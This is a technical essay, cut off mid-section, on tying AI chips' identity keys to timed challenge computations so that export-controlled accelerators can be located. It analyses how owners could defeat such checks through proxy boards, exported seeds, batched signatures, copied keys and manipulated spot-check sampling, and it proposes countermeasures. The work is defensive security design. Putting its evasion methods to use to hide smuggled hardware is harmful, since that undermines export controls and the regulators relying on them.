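# Making an AI chip use its identity key inside a challenge computation, so that no other machine can do the work

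## What a signed challenge result proves, and why one use of the key is not enough

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved them there anyway. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate of 100,000 GPUs smuggled in a single year, from a model whose results range from tens of thousands to one million depending on the assumptions. Regulators cannot reliably track a chip after its first export. This has drawn interest to attestation, which uses a signed or timed statement to show a remote party what hardware or code is running and, in this case, roughly where.

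### Timing a signed reply

In the simplest location check, a server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the chip a short message, the chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than light travels in half that time. That is 150 km for each millisecond of round trip, or about 100 km if the message went through optical fibre, where light is roughly a third slower. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* takes the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 600 km. A reply from southern China, more than 1,500 km away, would take at least 10 milliseconds.

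The signature matters because any machine can answer a plain ping. Each chip holds an identity key, a secret number unique to that chip. The landmark has the matching public key, which it can use to check the chip's signatures but not to make them. The identity key sits in the root of trust, a small protected processor on the chip that uses the key on request and should never release it.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues for delay measurements over other ways of locating a chip. Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within about 3 metres at best against 10 to 1,000 km for delay measurements, but equipment costing about $200 can fake the satellite signal, which may not reach the inside of a data centre anyway. A later technical note with the same title describes the procedure. The manufacturer issues each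 chip a certificate for its key. The chip opens an encrypted connection to one landmark, which passes the chip's address to other landmarks in range of the claimed location. Each of these pings the chip, typically 20 times, and keeps the shortest round-trip time, since congestion can only add delay. The chip must lie in the region where the resulting distance limits overlap. Published experiments on ordinary internet hosts have reached a precision of around 100 km, in one case with 80 landmarks across Europe.

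An owner gains little by delaying replies. AI Frontiers points out that a late reply only widens the area in which the chip might be, and an area covering half the globe is itself suspicious. Getting a reply back early is harder but sometimes possible. Landmarks usually convert delay into distance with a curve fitted to normal internet traffic, which is slower than light in fibre. IAPS warns that an owner with a private fibre line could send replies faster than the curve assumes, making the chip appear closer than it is. No line can exceed the physical limit of 150 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier can use that limit instead and accept a larger region.

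Cost estimates vary, but cost is not the main obstacle. IAPS estimates that a software-only scheme would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The estimates may differ because they assume the landmarks cover different amounts of the world. Rented cloud servers would cost less. Engineers have already demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

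In early December 2026, such checks were close to becoming law in the United States. Congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips. The version that a House committee approved in March lists pings as only one of about four acceptable methods (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). Nvidia announced on November 30 that newer cloud companies outside the United States must run its Fleet Intelligence software, which covers more than 100,000 GPUs and judges location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

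### The plain protocol and the proxy attack

A timed signature locates only the identity key. Export controls are about computing power, which comes from a different part of the hardware, the compute engine. This is the large programmable part of the accelerator, with its memory, that does the heavy arithmetic. Signing a ping doesn't use the compute engine, so a root of trust could keep answering landmarks for years from a board with no working compute engine.

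How much this matters depends on how firmly the key is attached to the compute engine. If both are on the same piece of silicon and nobody can remove the key, a ping already shows that the silicon is there, but not that the memory is still attached or that the chip still runs. This matters more for designs that add the key afterwards. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers fitting existing chips with a secondary processor that attests to their location. A ping to that processor locates only the processor. The paper also discusses "compute accounting", in which a data centre declares what its chips have been doing and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. If some accelerators have been moved elsewhere and their keys left behind, an inspector who counts keys will miscalculate the chip-hours.

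So a verifier (the party that sends the challenge and checks the answer) would like a single proof that the key and a full working accelerator are in the same place. The natural way to get one is to add a performance challenge: a computation so heavy that only a full accelerator can finish it within the time limit, for instance a long series of matrix multiplications on data that fills the accelerator's memory. Call the computation F and the identity key k. The plain protocol then goes like this:

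1. The verifier sends a challenge c, a fresh random number.
2. The compute engine calculates y = F(c).
3. The root of trust signs the pair, giving s = Sign(k; c, y), and the prover (the chip, together with its owner) returns y and s.
4. The verifier checks s against the chip's public key, checks that y is correct, and checks that the reply arrived in time.

A valid s shows that somebody applied the key to these numbers after c was sent. If F has no shortcut, a correct y shows that somebody did the work, and the response time shows that they did it on fast hardware. But these checks don't show that the machine with the key did the work, because a root of trust signs whatever number its host gives it and cannot check where y came from.

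The proxy attack exploits this. The owner leaves a stripped board at the declared site, with the root of trust and little else, and runs an accelerator abroad. The board forwards c to the accelerator, which calculates y and sends it back. The board then signs the result, so the verifier gets a correct answer with a genuine signature. Pings don't reveal the attack either, because the stripped board answers them itself.

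The only sign of the proxy is the extra travel time. If the honest computation takes time T and a message takes time r to go from the site to the foreign accelerator and back, the proxy needs T + r. With 10 seconds of work and a tenth of a second of travel, the delay adds 1 per cent, and run times on honest chips of the same model can easily differ by more than that because of clock speed and temperature. A slightly faster accelerator abroad would hide the delay. Shortening the work would make the delay easier to detect but give the verifier a much smaller sample of what the hardware can do.

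Any machine abroad that can compute F can do the work, whether or not it belongs with the key. This makes the attack cheaper, because one accelerator can serve many keys in turn. If each chip gets one 10-second challenge a day, at staggered times, a single accelerator could in principle do the computation for more than 8,000 stripped boards. Challenging every chip at the same moment prevents this sharing, though the owner can still pair each board with its own distant accelerator.

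Existing proposals for location checks address a related problem but not this one. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, most accelerators cannot run the network side of a location check, so an ordinary processor (CPU) handles it. The designers must make sure that this CPU only relays messages the accelerator has signed and cannot produce any itself. This rule ensures that the signature comes from the accelerator, but it does not prevent a proxy attack, in which the host sends the challenge to another machine, receives the result, and gets a genuine signature for it from the accelerator's root of trust.

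### Starting the work from a secret seed

The obvious fix is to use the key at the start. Instead of computing F(c), the prover computes F(z), where the seed z is the chip's signature on the challenge c, under a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message. Nobody without the key can predict z, so no accelerator can start computing F(z) until the chip has signed c. The verifier can check z afterwards with the public key and then check that y = F(z).

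This forces the chip to use its key first, but the work that follows does not need the key. If the seed passes from the root of trust to the compute engine through a driver, a host or memory that the owner's software can read, the owner can copy it. A typical modern signature is 64 bytes long. The stripped board produces it and sends it abroad in one short message, the foreign accelerator computes F(z) in 10 seconds, and the answer comes back. The delay is again T + r, as it was before the repair. Making F longer or harder does not help, because the seed stays the same size.

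The fix would work if the owner could never read the seed. The root of trust would have to pass it directly to a compute engine that runs known code and that the owner cannot access. This would require quite different hardware, not just a clever choice of computation.

### Calling the key many times

If one use of the key requires the attacker to make one trip, many uses should require many. The challenge can split the work into n steps, each of which needs a new key call, meaning one use of the identity key or of a function that depends on it. For example, in step i the root of trust signs (c, i), and the compute engine uses the signature in its next piece of work. With 1,000 steps, a distant accelerator would seem to need 1,000 messages from the root of trust.

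Using the key 1,000 times doesn't help if the owner can predict every input. Once the challenge c arrives, the owner knows that the root of trust will receive (c, 1), (c, 2) and so on up to (c, 1000). The stripped board can sign the whole list and send the 64 kilobytes of signatures in one transfer to the accelerator abroad, which can then use them without contacting the board again. Chaining the calls, so that each one signs the output of the one before, doesn't prevent this. The board has to make the signatures in order, but it can still complete the chain alone and send the result, because none of the signatures depends on the accelerator's work.

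The foreign accelerator can also do the work if the root of trust signs the true result of every step but the next step doesn't use the signature. The accelerator runs all 1,000 steps without interruption and sends the intermediate results to the board, which signs them all at once. The verifier receives 1,000 genuine signatures, but they provide no more assurance than a single one.

What defeats both kinds of batch is a loop in which each side has to wait for the other:

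yᵢ = F(yᵢ₋₁, zᵢ₋₁)

zᵢ = K(k; c, i, yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the result of the work in step i, K is the key call, zᵢ is its output, and c fixes the starting values. The root of trust cannot make its call until the compute engine has finished the step, and the compute engine cannot start the next step until it has the output. If the two are far apart, every step costs a round trip, so the proxy's extra time grows from r to n × r. With 1,000 steps and a tenth of a second per trip, a 10-second job takes 110 seconds. The messages themselves can be tiny, so bandwidth does not come into it. A faster accelerator abroad can win back some of the time spent on arithmetic but none of the time spent on travel. (How many steps a test should have, and what time limit, is a separate matter.)

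### Four requirements

These failures imply four requirements for a challenge that binds the computation to the key. Each requirement has a weak form that a designer could mistake for the real one.

1. *A fresh challenge.* An owner who can guess c can run the whole test while key and accelerator are still together, store the answer and then ship the accelerator. The same goes for a verifier that reuses challenges or draws them from a short list. A random number of 128 bits leaves too many possibilities for anyone to store the answers in advance; a date or a counter does not.

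2. *Key calls that depend on the work so far.* The dependence has to reach all the work in the step. If the key call takes in only one corner of a large result, a modest machine at the declared site might calculate that corner alone, run through the key calls ahead of time and send them abroad as a batch. Feeding the root of trust a hash of the full result (a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the result changes) closes this gap, provided that the result itself reflects the whole step.

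3. *Work that depends on each key output.* The output has to enter before the heavy part of the step. Take a design in which the compute engine does a large calculation from c and i alone and mixes in zᵢ₋₁ at the end. On paper every result depends on the key. In practice the accelerator abroad can finish all the large calculations beforehand, and a cheap processor at the site can do the mixing.

4. *No short secret whose export replaces the later calls.* This is the exported seed again, in a form that is easier to miss. Public-key signatures are slow, so an engineer may have the root of trust derive a temporary key from k and c and let faster circuits or software use that for the rest of the session. The loop still looks right, with every call depending on the work and every piece of work on a call. But if the owner's software can read the temporary key, 32 bytes go abroad and the accelerator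 there makes its own key calls. A key function so simple that the owner can work out its later outputs from a few earlier ones has the same defect.

A reviewer can check for the last of these with a thought experiment. Suppose the challenge stops at some step and the owner receives everything that the owner's software can read at that moment. If an accelerator abroad could then finish without calling back, the key calls after that step prove nothing about where the work happens. The requirement specifies "short" because large amounts of data take time to send, which gives some protection. Sending 80 gigabytes, the memory of one large accelerator, takes more than a minute over a line of 10 gigabits per second. That margin is thin, though, because owners can buy faster lines.

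### Three kinds of owner

Whether a loop that meets all four requirements is good enough depends on what the owner can do to the hardware. Many owners control only the software. They can replace the operating system and drivers, read whatever passes through the host and send it anywhere, but they don't alter the chip. Such an owner might want the accelerator to continue undeclared work while another machine takes the test, or might want to hide that it has broken down. Exporting a seed and batching the key calls require only copying and sending messages, so designs that allow either one fail against even the weakest opponent a verifier is likely to face. The loop rules out help from another country, and from another city if the steps are quick enough. Help from the next rack is harder to exclude, because a 10-metre cable adds only about 0.1 microseconds per round trip, or 100 microseconds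 over 1,000 steps. The host's software will usually add a longer delay, but even that may be too small to notice.

Other owners can also move the root of trust to a different board. For a separate security chip, this may take little more than careful soldering. Moving a key on the main silicon is much harder. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's key is "very small and difficult to remove", and according to the article, removing it would take highly specialised tools, though that might not deter a motivated actor. If an owner can move the key, a ping or a plain signed result proves very little. A loop of key calls is still useful evidence, because the moved key needs a full accelerator close by. To send one accelerator abroad, the owner has to leave an equally capable one beside its key, which removes most of the reason to send it. However, a single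 accelerator surrounded by a hundred transplanted keys could pass a hundred tests one after another, so a verifier who wants to guard against such an owner has to test all the chips at a site at once.

No entangling scheme can stop an owner who has copied the key. A verifier sees only the messages and their arrival times. The challenge, the key k and the computation determine everything in the messages, so an accelerator abroad with a copy of k can work them out by itself, making each key call right next to its compute engine. It then needs only one trip, for the final answer, instead of n. Meanwhile, a second copy of k on a cheap board at the declared site answers the pings. More steps, larger memory demands or a better key function make no difference, because a machine of equal speed with the same key can calculate whatever the genuine chip can. This applies to any scheme in which the chip's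 only secret is a number that somebody can copy.

People have extracted keys from trusted hardware before, so this limit is practical as well as theoretical. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security issue for location attestation, because whoever extracts it can fake the chip's location. Giving every chip its own key limits the damage, since an owner who copies one key can impersonate only that chip. How much this helps depends on how much work each extraction takes. A laboratory that spends weeks on each chip will not hide a shipment of 10,000, but if a method worked in minutes, signatures from that model of chip would prove very little. The remedies lie outside the computation: casings that destroy the key when someone opens them, or inspectors who visit the data centre and count the accelerators.

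## Signing every step of the computation

The simplest way to make the key and the compute engine wait for each other is to sign the result of every step and feed the signature into the next one. *Permacoin* (Miller, Juels and colleagues, 2014) describes such a loop in detail, but for a different purpose. It proposes a change to Bitcoin that would push participants to store pieces of a public archive on their own machines instead of renting space from a cloud company. This problem resembles that of testing an AI chip, because both require telling from messages alone whether someone's key and another resource are in the same place.

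### Permacoin's loop

Bitcoin participants, called miners, compete to solve a puzzle. Each round lasts about ten minutes, and the winner receives new coins. The usual puzzle needs only computing power, but Permacoin's also requires miners to store parts of a large file, notionally a petabyte. A trusted dealer cuts the file into small blocks (64 bytes each in the main cost estimates), and a hash of each miner's public key determines which blocks that miner stores.

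Miller and colleagues first describe a simple puzzle, which they later reject. The miner picks a random string s, and the positions of the blocks to read are computed from s, the public key, the puzzle number for the round and a counter. Every position can therefore be computed at the start. A miner who stores the blocks in the cloud can request all the needed ones in one message, or let the cloud company solve the puzzle, since solving it requires no secret.

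The final design puts a signature between each block and the next. Let p be the puzzle number, pk the public key, k the secret key, H a hash function and Bᵢ the block that the miner reads in step i. The first position comes from a hash of p, pk and s. Each step then has three parts:

1. Hash the previous signature together with the current block: hᵢ = H(p, pk, zᵢ₋₁, Bᵢ).
2. Sign the hash: zᵢ = Sign(k; hᵢ).
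3. Hash the signature to find the next block: rᵢ₊₁ = H(p, pk, zᵢ) mod ℓ, where ℓ is the number of blocks the miner stores.

Even the owner of the key cannot list the positions ahead of time, because finding block 7 requires signature 6, and making signature 6 requires the contents of block 6. If the key is at home and the blocks are in the cloud, every block requires a round trip between them.

A later scheme without signatures shows why they are essential here. *A Prunable Blockchain Consensus Protocol* (Chepurnoy, Larangeira and Ojiganov, 2016) adapts Permacoin to reward miners for keeping old blockchain records. In this version, each position depends on the previous piece of data, the public key and the puzzle number. Nobody can predict the order without the data, but a server that has the data can run the whole chain alone because every other input is public. One request and one reply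 would then replace all the round trips.

### What the round trips cost

Miller and colleagues give an example with 6,000 steps and a round trip of 45 milliseconds, which they consider typical for a regional internet connection. The round trips add 4.5 minutes, almost half of an average mining round. Reading a block from a local solid-state disk takes about 30 microseconds and hashing it takes at most 15 more, so a miner with local storage finishes the same 6,000 steps in roughly 0.27 seconds. With more than 13,333 steps, the round trips alone would take longer than an average mining round.

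A miner can reduce the effect of this delay, however, by starting many attempts, each with its own s, and continuing one while another waits for a block. In the paper's cost comparison, a remote read takes 30 milliseconds, but overlapping the requests reduces the effective time per step to 15 microseconds. Permacoin therefore relies partly on bandwidth usually costing more than a local disk. If bandwidth were free, remote storage would cost less per step than a local disk, and local storage would become cheaper only if the chain had more than about 4,000 steps.

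A chip test can be stricter than mining because the verifier supplies the challenge, and the prover must finish that particular chain by a deadline. Overlapping requests doesn't shorten a single chain, but it can help an owner with many stripped boards. While an accelerator abroad waits for one board's signature, it can work on another board's chain, so it need not lose any time to the round trips. The deadline on each chain still exposes the proxy. A verifier also has to be careful about granting a fresh challenge whenever the owner reports a crash, because the owner could then abandon any chain that was going badly, as miners can.

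### From a miner's key to a chip's key

On a chip, the compute engine's result takes the place of the data block. The work in each step is still yᵢ = F(yᵢ₋₁, zᵢ₋₁), and the key call becomes a signature:

zᵢ = Sign(k; c, i, zᵢ₋₁, H(yᵢ))

Permacoin's steps involve almost no work beyond fetching a block, but here F must require enough computation to need a full accelerator. Computing the hash H(yᵢ) also takes time. *ExclaveFL* (2024) reports 687 milliseconds to hash 1 gigabyte on a virtual machine with four processors, and a few milliseconds to sign the hash. A designer should therefore keep each step's result small or have the compute engine do the hashing.

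The bigger difference is in why the key stays where it is. Miller and colleagues assume that a substantial fraction of miners will not share their keys, because anyone who has a miner's key can spend that miner's coins. Benet, Dalrymple and Greco (2017), in *Proof of Replication*, make the same point about storage proofs in general: requiring a signature discourages outsourcing, since the prover would have to reveal the private key to the outside provider. (Some puzzles strengthen this deterrent by putting the key at risk on purpose.)

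A chip owner can share the key with a second machine of their own without risking theft, because no stranger sees the key and it doesn't give access to any money. Fear of theft, which discourages key sharing in Permacoin, therefore won't prevent it here, so the hardware must make the key impossible to export.

Some signing hardware lets its key be copied out. *Zirah* (Bin Junaid, 2026) describes a home-built signing device with two keys. It kept a conventional key inside an ATECC608, a cheap security chip that generates keys and signs with them internally. The second key was for ML-DSA, a newer signature standard designed to resist quantum computers. This key was 4,032 bytes, too big for the ATECC608, whose largest storage slot holds 416 bytes, so it was stored in the ordinary memory of a microcontroller. On an early board with read protection still off, a debugger copied the ML-DSA key out,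 and the copy produced a valid signature without the device. The conventional key stayed inside its chip, but it moved to a new board when Bin Junaid moved the chip.

According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each Nvidia GPU has an identity key fused into its hardware. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key that signs its reports. Both keys would have to stay inside the chip.

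### Choosing the signing function

Many signature schemes mix a fresh random number into every signature, so the prover can choose among many valid signatures for the same message. Suppose the signature selects which data the next step uses, and a cheating prover has kept only a tenth of the data at the declared site. It can request new signatures on the same message until one selects data stored there, which takes ten calls on average. At 2.3 milliseconds per call, a speed some data-centre chips reach, those calls take 23 milliseconds, about half the 45-millisecond trip they avoid. Retrying gains little if every signature leads to equally heavy work and all of that work needs the accelerator.

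Deterministic signing removes most of this choice. The signer derives the "random" number from the key and the message, so repeating the call gives the same signature. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification*, which describes an open design for a root of trust, requires this for ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve signature. A verifier cannot tell from the public key whether the signer followed this rule, so it has to trust the hardware to do so, as it already trusts the hardware to guard the key. Anyone can also turn a valid ECDSA signature, a pair of numbers (r, s), into a second valid one by changing the sign of s. In the example above, this would raise the cheat's chance of hitting local data from 10 to 19 per cent per call. Accepting only the smaller of the two possible values of s prevents this.

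Determinism also makes some physical attacks easier, and an owner with physical access to the chip is well placed to try them. *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, finds no reason to prefer deterministic ML-DSA signing and calls randomised signing essential where an attacker might disturb the chip or measure its emissions. Bin Junaid cites earlier work showing that someone can attack the key by causing errors while a deterministic signer of this type signs the same message twice.

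A better answer may be to keep the randomness but have the root of trust refuse to sign more than once for any pair (c, i). The owner might try to erase its record of signed pairs by cutting the power, so it could draw a random session number at the start and include it in every signature. A restart would then force the owner to redo the whole chain while the verifier is still timing the response. The step signatures also need a label that no other service on the chip uses. Otherwise the owner could get a second signature by presenting the same message as something else, such as a reply to a location ping.

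Signing thousands of times adds a risk, because a small flaw in the random numbers used for signing can reveal the key. *TPMScan* (Svenda, Dufka and colleagues, 2024) examined 78 firmware versions of Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security chips or firmware found in most PCs. In some older Intel versions, 32 bits of each ECDSA random number were always the same, so nine signatures were enough to calculate the private key. An earlier attack, TPM-Fail, needed precise timings of about 1,300 signatures. One test of 1,000 steps produces more than a hundred times as many signatures as the nine-signature attack needs. Two tests produce enough for TPM-Fail, and the owner can time every call. Intel's later firmware does not have the nine-signature flaw, but the keys of affected chips can still be calculated from their old signatures.

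A **message authentication code** (MAC) is a short tag calculated from a message and a secret key. It is far faster to compute than a signature, and each message has only one correct tag under a given key, so retrying can't produce a different one. But checking a tag requires the same key that made it. The verifier would need a database of every chip's key, and anyone who stole the database could run the chains on any machine. The verifier could also forge a chip's answers, which makes MACs poorly suited to use between governments that distrust each other.

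One way around this is to share the secret only after the test is over. At the start, the root of trust draws a temporary MAC key, which it keeps inside and uses for every step. After the last step, it releases the temporary key, along with a signature made with the identity key. The signature covers the temporary key, the challenge, the number of calls and a running hash of everything the root of trust received. The verifier can then recompute every tag. The temporary key must be new in each session. If it depended only on k and c, the owner could run a dummy session to get it, send it abroad and let the accelerator there finish the real chain alone.

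Miller and colleagues rejected RSA, a widely used signature method, for Permacoin because they wanted miners to spend money on storage and not on processors for signing. Permacoin's signature scheme uses only hashes. The secret key is a long list of random strings. Hashing the strings in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on produces a Merkle tree, whose single top value (the root) is the public key. To sign, the miner hashes the message to select strings from the list, then reveals each one with its "path", the few neighbouring hashes that link it to the root. A puzzle step reveals one string, and claiming the reward at the end requires revealing a larger set.

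This suits mining because a miner who gives a server half of the strings lets it steal the reward, while a miner who holds half of them back has to answer a call in about every second step. It works badly with a chip's identity key, since every signature uses up part of the key and a 6,000-step test requires a list of more than 12,000 strings. Worse, an owner could have the chip sign dummy messages until it had revealed the whole list, then send the strings abroad, about 180 kilobytes at 15 bytes each. The accelerator there could then finish the test alone. Permacoin can tolerate this because the recipient could steal the miner's reward, but a chip owner faces no such risk.

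### How fast security chips sign

The compute engine has to wait while the root of trust signs, so signing speed limits how many steps a test can have. Published signing speeds vary widely.

Caliptra is the most relevant design. AMD, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others develop it together. Saarinen (2025) notes in *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks* that the first version is in commercial data-centre chips. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra can sign on behalf of other parts of the same chip, which a key call requires. In the specification for version 2.1, an ECDSA signature takes 2.332 milliseconds at a clock speed of 400 MHz, or 428 signatures per second. A one-block MAC takes 0.775 microseconds in hardware, about 1/3,000 of the signature time, or 4.83 microseconds when firmware handles the data.

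| Device | Operation | Time per call | Time for 1,000 calls | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 2.1 (specified) | MAC, through firmware | 4.83 microseconds | 5 milliseconds | CHIPS Alliance |
| Caliptra 2.1 (specified) | ECDSA P-384 signature | 2.3 milliseconds | 2.3 seconds | CHIPS Alliance |
| AMD secure processor | Signed attestation report | Under 7 milliseconds | Under 7 seconds | *ExclaveFL* |
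| PC TPMs, 45 firmware versions | ECDSA P-256 signature | About 10 to 500 milliseconds | 10 seconds to 8 minutes | Svenda and colleagues |
| ATECC608 | ECDSA P-256 signature | 95 and 130 milliseconds (two runs) | About 2 minutes | Bin Junaid |
| STM32F407 microcontroller | ML-DSA-65 signature | 58 to 520 milliseconds | About 3.6 minutes | Bin Junaid |

At Caliptra's speed, 1,000 signatures would add 2.3 seconds to a 10-second job, which seems acceptable. A designer might instead attach a security chip like the ATECC608 to an existing accelerator, but the chip would sign so slowly that the accelerator would be idle for most of the test. The designer would then have to use fewer steps or replace the signatures with MACs.

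Timings of complete attestation procedures are a poor guide to signing speed. *TPM-Attest* (2026) reports 2.10 seconds for one signed TPM report on an Intel PC, but that is how long an entire command-line tool takes to run. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports 1.16 seconds to attest an Intel virtual machine together with an Nvidia H200. That time includes collecting both sets of measurements and having them verified, so the signatures probably account for only a small part of it.

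Signing time can also vary from call to call. ML-DSA signers produce candidate signatures and discard those that fail a test, and Bin Junaid's device needed from 1 to 24 attempts, at about 27 milliseconds each. That variation could easily hide a 45-millisecond round trip on a single step, but over 1,000 steps the average signing time should settle to within a few milliseconds of its expected value, so a round trip on every step would be detectable.

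### What the verifier has to check

After the test, the prover sends a transcript listing each step's signature and the hash of its result. With ECDSA P-384 and a 48-byte hash, the transcript takes 144 bytes per step, or 144 kilobytes for 1,000 steps. With ML-DSA-65, whose signatures are 3,309 bytes each, 1,000 steps take about 3.4 megabytes. The verifier checks each step in order, confirming that the signature is valid and that it covers c, the step number, the previous signature and the stated hash.

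If every check passes, the checks show that the root of trust made 1,000 signatures in this order after receiving the challenge, but not that anyone did the work in between. The root of trust signs any hash it receives, so a stripped board can get signatures for 1,000 random "results" in 2.3 seconds. Every signature in the chain would be valid, and the board would finish sooner than a chip that did the work.

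Permacoin avoids this problem because its verifiers can easily check the work. The dealer publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the whole file, and the miner submits each block with its path to that root. The verifier repeats the chain, checking signatures instead of making them. For a 20-step puzzle on a 20-terabyte file, Miller and colleagues estimate a proof of about 20 kilobytes that takes 6 milliseconds to check. If proof size and checking time grow in proportion to the number of steps, a 6,000-step proof would be about 6 megabytes and take about 1.8 seconds to check.

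The verifier cannot check the result of a fresh matrix calculation against a published root, so it has to redo the work. Unlike the prover, it has no deadline, so it can use a slower machine. It also already has the signatures, so several machines can check different steps at once if each step starts from a small enough input. The calculation must give exactly the same bits on every correct machine, because any rounding difference changes the hash.

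### Spot checks

Redoing every step would cost the verifier as much computing as the test itself. Checking a random sample is much cheaper, provided the prover commits to the whole transcript before learning which steps the verifier will choose:

1. By the deadline, the prover sends the transcript, or the root of a Merkle tree built over it if the transcript is large.
2. The verifier picks a set of steps at random.
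3. For each of these, the prover supplies the input and result, with Merkle paths if it sent only a root.
4. The verifier redoes those steps and compares the results with the hashes in the transcript.

A prover challenged in part 3 on a step it faked will fail, because if it calculates the true result then, that result won't match the hash it already committed to.

Suppose the prover faked 10% of the steps and the verifier checks 50 at random. Each check has a 90% chance of landing on an honest step, so the probability that all 50 miss the fraud is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% (0.45% for a 1,000-step job if the verifier never picks the same step twice). For a 10-second job of 1,000 steps, the checks take half a second on an equally fast accelerator. Smaller frauds are harder to catch. If 1% of the steps are faked, 50 checks miss the fraud 61% of the time, and the verifier would need about 530 checks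 to reduce that to 0.5%.

Whether a small fraud matters depends on what the cheat gains from it. Leaving signing time aside, the same job of 1,000 steps takes 10 seconds if each step needs 10 milliseconds of work. Using an accelerator 100 kilometres away adds at least a millisecond per step for the round trip through optical fibre, which brings the total to 11 seconds. If the board at the declared site makes up 100 of the results, it skips both the work and the trip for those steps, and the other 900 take 9.9 seconds. The proxy then appears to be on time, and about 50 checks are the right number for catching it.

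With a distant proxy, the board has to fake much more. If each trip takes a tenth of a second, an overseas accelerator could complete only 109 of the 1,000 steps in 12 seconds. The board would have to fake the other 891, and five spot checks would all miss the faked steps only about once in 65,000 tests. The number of spot checks and the time limit therefore have to be set together.

The verifier should also choose the sample of steps to check, at random and only after the transcript arrives. Designers sometimes save a message by deriving the sample from a hash of the transcript, but this lets the prover work out which steps will be checked. A prover who has faked 10% of the steps, including the last, can then keep changing the last result and signing it again until the sample misses every fake. Each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, so this takes about 200 tries, or less than half a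 second at Caliptra's signing speed. A root of trust that signs each step only once would also prevent this, but having the verifier choose the sample works on any chip.

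## Letting the key decide which memory is read

In Permacoin, each signature decides which block the miner reads next. Signing limits such a loop to a few hundred steps per second, even on a fast root of trust. Three years before Permacoin, researchers working on small sensors designed a similar loop around a much faster keyed function, which picks tens of thousands of memory addresses in a few seconds. They were trying to repair software attestation, an older technique.

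### Timed checksums

Software attestation checks for malicious code on a device that has no security hardware. The verifier sends a random number, and the device expands it into a pseudo-random sequence of memory addresses. The device reads each address in turn and mixes the contents into a running checksum. The verifier knows what the memory should contain, so it can do the same calculation. It accepts the device if the checksum matches its own and arrives on time.

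The time limit is needed because malicious code can still pass the check, but takes longer to do so. The code occupies some of the memory, so some reads will land on it. To return the right checksum, it has to keep a clean copy of whatever it overwrote, check every address before reading, and redirect reads of its own addresses to that copy. This takes a few extra instructions per read, which add up to a measurable delay over thousands of reads.

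*TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* (2025), a scheme of this kind, lists SWATT and Pioneer as early examples. It also cites a formal analysis by Armknecht and colleagues, whose security proof requires, among other conditions, that the memory's contents be incompressible. Otherwise, malicious code could compress the original contents and occupy the freed space. Real software often fails this condition. For example, Shankar, Chew and Tygar (2004) found in *Side effects are not sufficient to authenticate software* that a Linux kernel compressed to a third of its size.

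The checksum does not identify the device, so any machine with a copy of the memory can compute it, and a faster machine will finish early. SWATT avoids this by requiring the device to communicate only with the verifier during the test, as Shankar and colleagues point out. An engineer can isolate a sensor on a workbench in this way, but a verifier cannot isolate a chip in somebody else's data centre. *Approaches to Quantum Remote Memory Attestation* (Laeuchli and Trujillo Rasua, 2025) still lists this as an open problem for conventional computers without trusted hardware.

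### Side effects of the processor

An early attempt to fix this tied the checksum to the processor's internal behaviour. As a processor reads memory, it records recently used addresses and data, and counts events such as branches. Kennell and Jamieson (2003), in *Establishing the Genuinity of Remote Computer Systems*, mixed these records into the checksum, so that any other kind of machine would have to simulate them. A 133 MHz Pentium completed their test in 7.93 seconds, while a general-purpose simulator on a 2.4 GHz Pentium 4 took 18.53 seconds, even without reproducing the records.

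Shankar and colleagues replied with an attack that hid extra code on the genuine processor. It took 35% longer than the honest program, right at the limit the test allowed. They had to reconstruct the test from its published description, and they ran it on a different processor. In *An analysis of proposed attacks against genuinity tests*, Kennell and Jamieson (2004) objected that the reconstruction left out the records that were hardest to fake, and that the attack's timing did not include the work of analysing each new test.

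A second objection, more serious for export controls, is that the test identifies at best a type of processor, because two physically identical machines running the same kernel produce the same checksum. Kennell and Jamieson describe the evidence as what one expects from a microprocessor "of a specific type". A smuggled accelerator of the same model would therefore produce the correct checksum for a stripped board. Shankar and colleagues described a possible $2-a-month service that forwards a game console's tests to a server with the genuine hardware.

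### A keyed function inside the loop

*Lightweight Remote Attestation using Physical Functions* (Schulz, Wachsmann and Sadeghi, 2011) uses a physically unclonable function (PUF) in every step. A PUF is a circuit whose outputs depend on tiny manufacturing variations unique to the device. The paper assumes an ideal PUF: it always gives the same output for the same input, nobody can predict its output for a new input, and tampering changes it irreversibly. A footnote allows a simpler substitute, a keyed hash with a hard-wired key, which is the obvious choice on a chip that already has a root of trust.

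Call the hardware function K, whichever form it takes. Let σᵢ be the running checksum after step i, gᵢ the state of the address generator G, and M[a] the memory block at address a. The challenge c sets g₀, which in turn gives the starting values σ₀ and z₀. Each step then has three lines:

1. zᵢ = K(σᵢ₋₁): the hardware function takes the running checksum.
2. (aᵢ, gᵢ) = G(gᵢ₋₁, zᵢ₋₁): the generator takes the hardware function's previous output and produces the next address.
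3. σᵢ = S(σᵢ₋₁, M[aᵢ]): the device reads the block at that address and updates the checksum.

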